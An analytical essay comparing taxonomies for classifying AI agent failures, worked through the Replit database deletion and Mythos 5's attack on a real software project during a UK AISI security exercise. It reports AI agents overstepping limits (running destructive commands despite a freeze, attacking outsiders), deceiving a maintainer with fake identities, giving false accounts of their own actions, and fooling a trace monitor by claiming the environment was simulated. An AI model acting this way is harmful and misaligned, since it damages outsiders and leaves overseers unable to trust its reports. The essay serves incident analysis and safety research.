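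A taxonomy that requires one cause per failure doesn't work when experts disagree about the cause. In and colleagues drop that requirement and rank the steps by how many experts marked them. A developer can start with a step that all three experts blamed and treat the others as possible causes. Earlier tests of language models on this task accepted only one right answer, and the models performed close to chance. They did much better when the researchers sampled several answers from a model and compared them with all the experts' reasons.

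Outsiders also have a different problem because they can't see most mechanisms. Shekkizhar and colleagues often found agents filing reports that said a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. From the report alone, this looks the same as a deliberate lie. The researchers could tell the difference because they had logs of each agent's actions and files, but a customer on the other side of a negotiation would have only the report.

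Ordinary users need a taxonomy they can understand. In *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, Beyer (2026) argues that existing taxonomies serve the people who build AI and neglect those who use it. While using Claude for legal research, Beyer collected 22 error patterns over more than 660 hours of work. Six of them are usually called "hallucination". These include filling a gap with a plausible invention, importing an association from training that doesn't apply, and confirming an answer when asked to check it. Beyer writes that giving the model more source material may help with a gap but can make a false association worse.

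These patterns are easy to recognise, and some have vivid names, such as "Capability Amnesia" for a model that loses track of a tool it has already used. But they come from one person's project, which Beyer admits is the main weakness, and no second coder has tested them. Beyer also labels each pattern with a cause, such as "architectural" or "training artifact", but these labels are guesses based only on conversations. A developer who received one in a bug report would still have to investigate from scratch, so the descriptions of what happened would be more useful.

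### Recording symptom, mechanism and remedy separately

Most of these objections are to using one label for several purposes. A layered scheme has separate fields for the observed symptom, the mechanism that produced it, and the remedy, and the coder can fill in one without knowing the others.

An agent that keeps repeating a failed request shows why this helps. The first two rows of this table come from Li and colleagues, and the third comes from one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, in which the repeated requests cost $2,400 over a weekend.

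| Symptom | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps repeating a failed request | It does not use the error message it received | Limit retries and improve how the agent recovers |
| The agent keeps repeating a failed request | The request is valid, but the outside service has changed or is unavailable | Check the service's version and data format |
| The system keeps repeating a failed request | The scaffold's retry code does not treat a garbled reply as a reason to stop | Wait longer between attempts and stop after such replies |

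All three would probably count as "step repetition" in MAST. That label is accurate, but an engineer couldn't tell from it whether to change the agent, the connection or the retry code.

Li and colleagues' scheme has four fields: whether the agent, its surroundings or both were responsible; the type of failure; the stage of the work; and the ability involved, such as planning or acting. In a pilot, coders reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. After the team revised the rules, two people independently coded 150 GitHub failures and reached 0.71 for responsibility and 0.65 for type. These figures are lower than those for MAST and the other taxonomies in the earlier table, but the coders had 65 types to choose from. The lower figures are probably closer to what a company should expect when its own engineers use a detailed scheme.

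Separate fields also make it possible to test whether a symptom predicts its cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) coded 385 faults from 40 open-source projects by type, symptom and root cause, then searched for combinations that occurred together. It measured each combination by its support, the share of all faults that have both features, and its confidence, the share of faults with the symptom that also have the cause. Suppose 20 of the 385 faults involve failed logins, and 15 of those come from code that doesn't renew an expired password. Support is 15/385, or about 4 per cent, and confidence is 15/20, or 75 per cent. An engineer who sees a failed login would then know to check the password renewal code first.

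Shah and colleagues found strong links between failed logins and faulty renewal code, and between wrong times and bad date conversions. These links describe faults they had already coded, so someone still needs to check them on new ones. They also come from ordinary code around the model. The two most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28 per cent) and changes in other software that the project relied on (22 per cent). Of the 145 developers asked about the taxonomy, 84 per cent said it covered the faults they had met, but some wanted more on the failures whose mechanism is hardest to establish, which are poor coordination between agents and output that is valid in form but wrong in meaning.

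This study could record causes because each fault had a closed report, and the change that fixed it often showed what had been wrong. Public incident databases rarely include fixes, but they could use the same fields if they allowed "unknown", as the Agent Incident Registry does. A user could report that an agent had deleted the wrong folder, and the mechanism field could stay empty until the developer had rerun the task. If researchers later found they had misunderstood the mechanism, they could correct that field without changing the record of what happened.

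## How do the schemes classify the same incident?

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted an application's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. The agent belonged to Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. The user was Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was documenting the project on X.

Lemkin wrote that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It ran a database command anyway and deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

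Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating live databases from development ones, making backups easier to restore, and adding a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. The AI Incident Database's editors recorded that the agent had "reportedly" run unauthorised commands, a sensible qualification because the public evidence is mostly Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's posts.

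### Six ways to code the deletion

| Scheme | Code | Evidence it needs | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, mistake or violation | Mistake about the data, violation of the freeze, or both | The model's exact input before the command, and reruns with and without the freeze | Clearer database messages for a mistake; tighter permissions for a violation |
| HFACS | Decision error or violation; technological environment; operational process | Replit's design and review records | Keep live data apart from test data |
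| Ezell and colleagues' factors | Excessive tool access; a decision-making error | Activity logs, system documentation, details of the agent's tools | Remove the access, or require approval for destructive commands |
| CSET's mechanisms | AI failure | A detailed news story | Test the agent more thoroughly |
| MIT's causal fields | AI; unintentional; after deployment | A detailed news story | None in particular |
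| Mechanism-based class | Context handling, if the freeze had dropped out of the input or lost its influence | The input at each step, and reruns that repeat the freeze just before the command | Enforce the freeze in software instead of relying on the conversation |

The first row has several answers because the public record supports more than one. If the agent thought the database was already empty, it had some reason to think the command would destroy nothing, and running it would be a mistake. The agent could still have broken the freeze knowingly. A slip is less likely, since nothing suggests that the agent meant to run a different command.

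With HFACS, a coder would look at Replit's decision to let an experimental agent reach live data, but the scheme's supervisory level is awkward to apply. In aviation, the pilot and the supervisor usually work for the same organisation, whereas this agent's supervisor, Lemkin, was a customer. He had complained days earlier that the agent was inventing data, so a coder could record a "failure to correct a known problem" and blame either Replit for not fixing the agent or Lemkin for continuing to use it.

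The CSET and MIT codes are the easiest to assign and the least useful to an engineer. MIT's "unintentional" is probably right, because nobody wanted the data gone. But it would fit equally well if the agent had knowingly ignored the freeze, so the code doesn't distinguish a mistake from a violation.

Ezell and colleagues' contextual factors include excessive tool access and tools whose output the agent can't fully see, and both may apply here. For example, if the query came back empty because of a connection fault, the agent's belief about the data was a reasonable inference from bad information. Only someone with the activity log could check whether this happened.

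Beyer's "Prior Decay" is a candidate for the last row. The term describes constraints that gradually lose their effect as a conversation grows, and Lemkin's project had been running for more than a week. Replit could test for it by placing the same instruction at different distances from the command.

Masad's main fix, separating the databases, works whether the deletion was a mistake or a violation, so Replit didn't need to settle which it was first. The distinction matters more for predicting what else the agent might do. An agent that misread an empty result may be safe once it gets better information, but an agent that disregards a freeze may also disregard an instruction not to email customers, and separate databases won't prevent that.

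### What does "I panicked" tell an investigator?

If a technician said this, an HFACS coder would record an adverse mental state and might recommend practising emergencies. The same statement from an agent may not be enough to support that code. Something in a model may play a slightly similar role. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiments, repeated failure raised an internal measure that helped push one model towards cheating, but they found it by measuring activations, not by asking the model how it felt.

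A simpler explanation for the agent's choice of word is that people who describe deleting a database by accident often say they panicked, and a model trained on their accounts is likely to produce something similar when an angry user demands a reason. In the same conversation, the agent was also wrong about the restore function, a claim Lemkin could check.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with the explanation it gave when asked. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model's explanation described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one.

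Traces written before the answer can also leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into the prompts of multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared on average in 25 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. These models are old, but the evidence from 2026 is not much more reassuring.

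Beyer describes Claude writing some updates to the wrong project folder. When Beyer pointed this out, Claude defended the choice on the grounds that the file existed there and the write had succeeded. It didn't mention that it had never checked which folder was correct. Beyer calls this "Retrospective Coherence Bias" and warns that asking a model to review its own failure may produce more of the same reasoning. This is one user's anecdote, which is too little to support Beyer's suggestion that the problem may be permanent. Replit's agent, by contrast, confessed to everything, but its confession is no better as evidence than Claude's defence if a model produces whatever explanation fits the conversation.

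On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their traces, and Anthropic assumed they believed it. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents and examining activations, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. It then attributed the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness.

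One of those incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, whose answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also tested an automated monitor that reads traces after the event, but it would have missed this incident because it treated the model's claim that the environment was simulated as true.

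An investigator can still use a model's account as a source of hypotheses. For example, "I saw empty results" can be checked against the log, but "I panicked" is of little use until someone defines how to measure panic.

### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a security exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations; Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

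In the most serious run, in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

HFACS suits this incident better than Replit's, because AISI published causes that fit every level:

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The agent attacked an outside project and deceived its maintainer |
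| Preconditions | In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution |
| Unsafe supervision | AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened |
| Organisational influences | AISI had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable |

The lower three rows lead to remedies, which AISI has begun to adopt: tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that a task can be solved as intended. These rows don't fully explain the top row, because AISI says that in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed.

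CSET's scheme would code the incident as an "AI failure", like the Replit deletion, because no person meant any harm. MIT's fields separate the two incidents, since this attack was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and the AI's act therefore counts as intentional. Timing is harder to code because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, but AISI was testing it with some safeguards off, in a configuration the public couldn't use. Ezell and colleagues would class the open internet connection and the faulty instructions as contextual factors. The cognitive error would be in understanding if the model misjudged the situation, and in decision-making if it didn't.

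### Did Mythos 5 misjudge the situation or disregard it?

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggests that it thought they were part of the exercise. If so, it made a mistake, and correcting that belief should have stopped it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) treats the conduct as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

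AISI and Anthropic both tested this by restarting models partway through the recorded run, with simulated tools and an edited history. Long tasks exceed what a model can take in at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the history with a summary, and AISI made its edits in that summary. The Anthropic results in the table come from *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), on the news site Bot Mutiny, and the AISI results come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

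| Starting point | Change to the history | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | None | Began it in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | Its own reasoning notes possible harm to real people | Began it in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | The history shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |
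| About to submit the code (AISI) | 16 edits indicating that the maintainer is real and uninvolved | Continued in all 25 replays |
| About to submit the code (AISI) | The same 16 edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The early replays fit the "mistake" category fairly well. A reminder of possible harm usually kept the model from starting, so it had probably overlooked the harm rather than dismissed it. Across the models AISI replayed, harm to real people came up in the traces of only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where the model attacked.

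The later replays are much harder to call a mistake. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in several other models, although for some of them it nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

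This gap also shows a problem with classifying errors by whether a model can give the right answer under slightly different conditions. That test would misclassify the attack as slip-like because Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked. The attack was a long campaign of deception, and a quick reminder late in the run would not have fixed it.

"Violation" fits the later replays better. The model could state the limits of the exercise, and the explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 replays, so it was able to comply. However, the replays gave the model information it did not have in July. They show that it would probably have continued even if it had known the maintainer was real, but they don't show that it knew. In the original run, nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people either. AISI says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

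Järviniemi and colleagues propose something in between, which they call "motivated reasoning". They asked models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

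Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Less capable Claude models produced fewer such arguments, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. But one-sided errors don't require a motive, because a model already convinced that everything around it is part of an exercise will also misread evidence in one direction.

Järviniemi and colleagues report one result that counts against this alternative. As Mythos 5 continued, it became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated, even though the evidence did not support this. The result isn't decisive, because each step also added more text in which the model had treated the maintainer as a target. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they lack details of the training.

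A person can also talk themselves into believing that a rule doesn't apply. Reason's questions work poorly in this case because they depend on whether someone knowingly broke a rule, and self-persuasion makes that unclear. DeepMind's division between mistakes and misalignment has the same problem because it depends on what the system knew.

The distinction is still useful when the replay results are clearer. In another incident Anthropic reviewed, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The attack therefore looks like a mistake, and clearer instructions would probably help.

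Replays also have a limitation, because a model that calls them simulated is correct. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results. In a separate evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, the traces from 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with less than 10 per cent for Mythos 5.

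That evaluation also suggests that a model's reasons for stopping can help predict its behaviour. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. When GPT-5.5 stopped, the reasons in its traces were mostly practical obstacles, while those in Opus 5's traces were mostly that the attack was harmful or out of scope. These reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller, which its rate alone would not show. Its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the attack in 7 per cent of runs.

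It is less clear whether anyone has found a remedy. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training contributed to the better behaviour of newer Claude models, but AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

### What does "dishonesty" add?

Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and, according to Bot Mutiny, assessed this separately from how far the model had exceeded its task. It judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in Mythos 5's earlier incident, because the model had first tried permitted methods and the faulty instructions had made it nearly impossible to succeed with them, but it judged the dishonesty worse than anything it had seen before.

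This separation is reasonable because misjudging the target might explain why Mythos 5 attacked that project, but not what the model told people afterwards. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer objected to the code, the model publicly called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. An investigator can see from these actions, without relying on the trace, that the statement was false and helped the attack.

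The word still leaves open whether the model took the maintainer for a character in an exercise. If it did, its lies were closer to bluffing in a game, although they reached a real person either way. Human error schemes have no separate category for lying, because a lie can be part of a violation or a way of covering up a mistake. A harm taxonomy would hardly register the deception either, because it failed. Even California's deception clause probably wouldn't apply, because it concerns models that deceive their developers and the maintainer was an outsider.

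The label "dishonesty" suggests a remedy that the other labels don't. A developer can forbid agents from posing as human or vouching for their own work from a second account, and can check the logs for both without knowing what the model believed about the maintainer.
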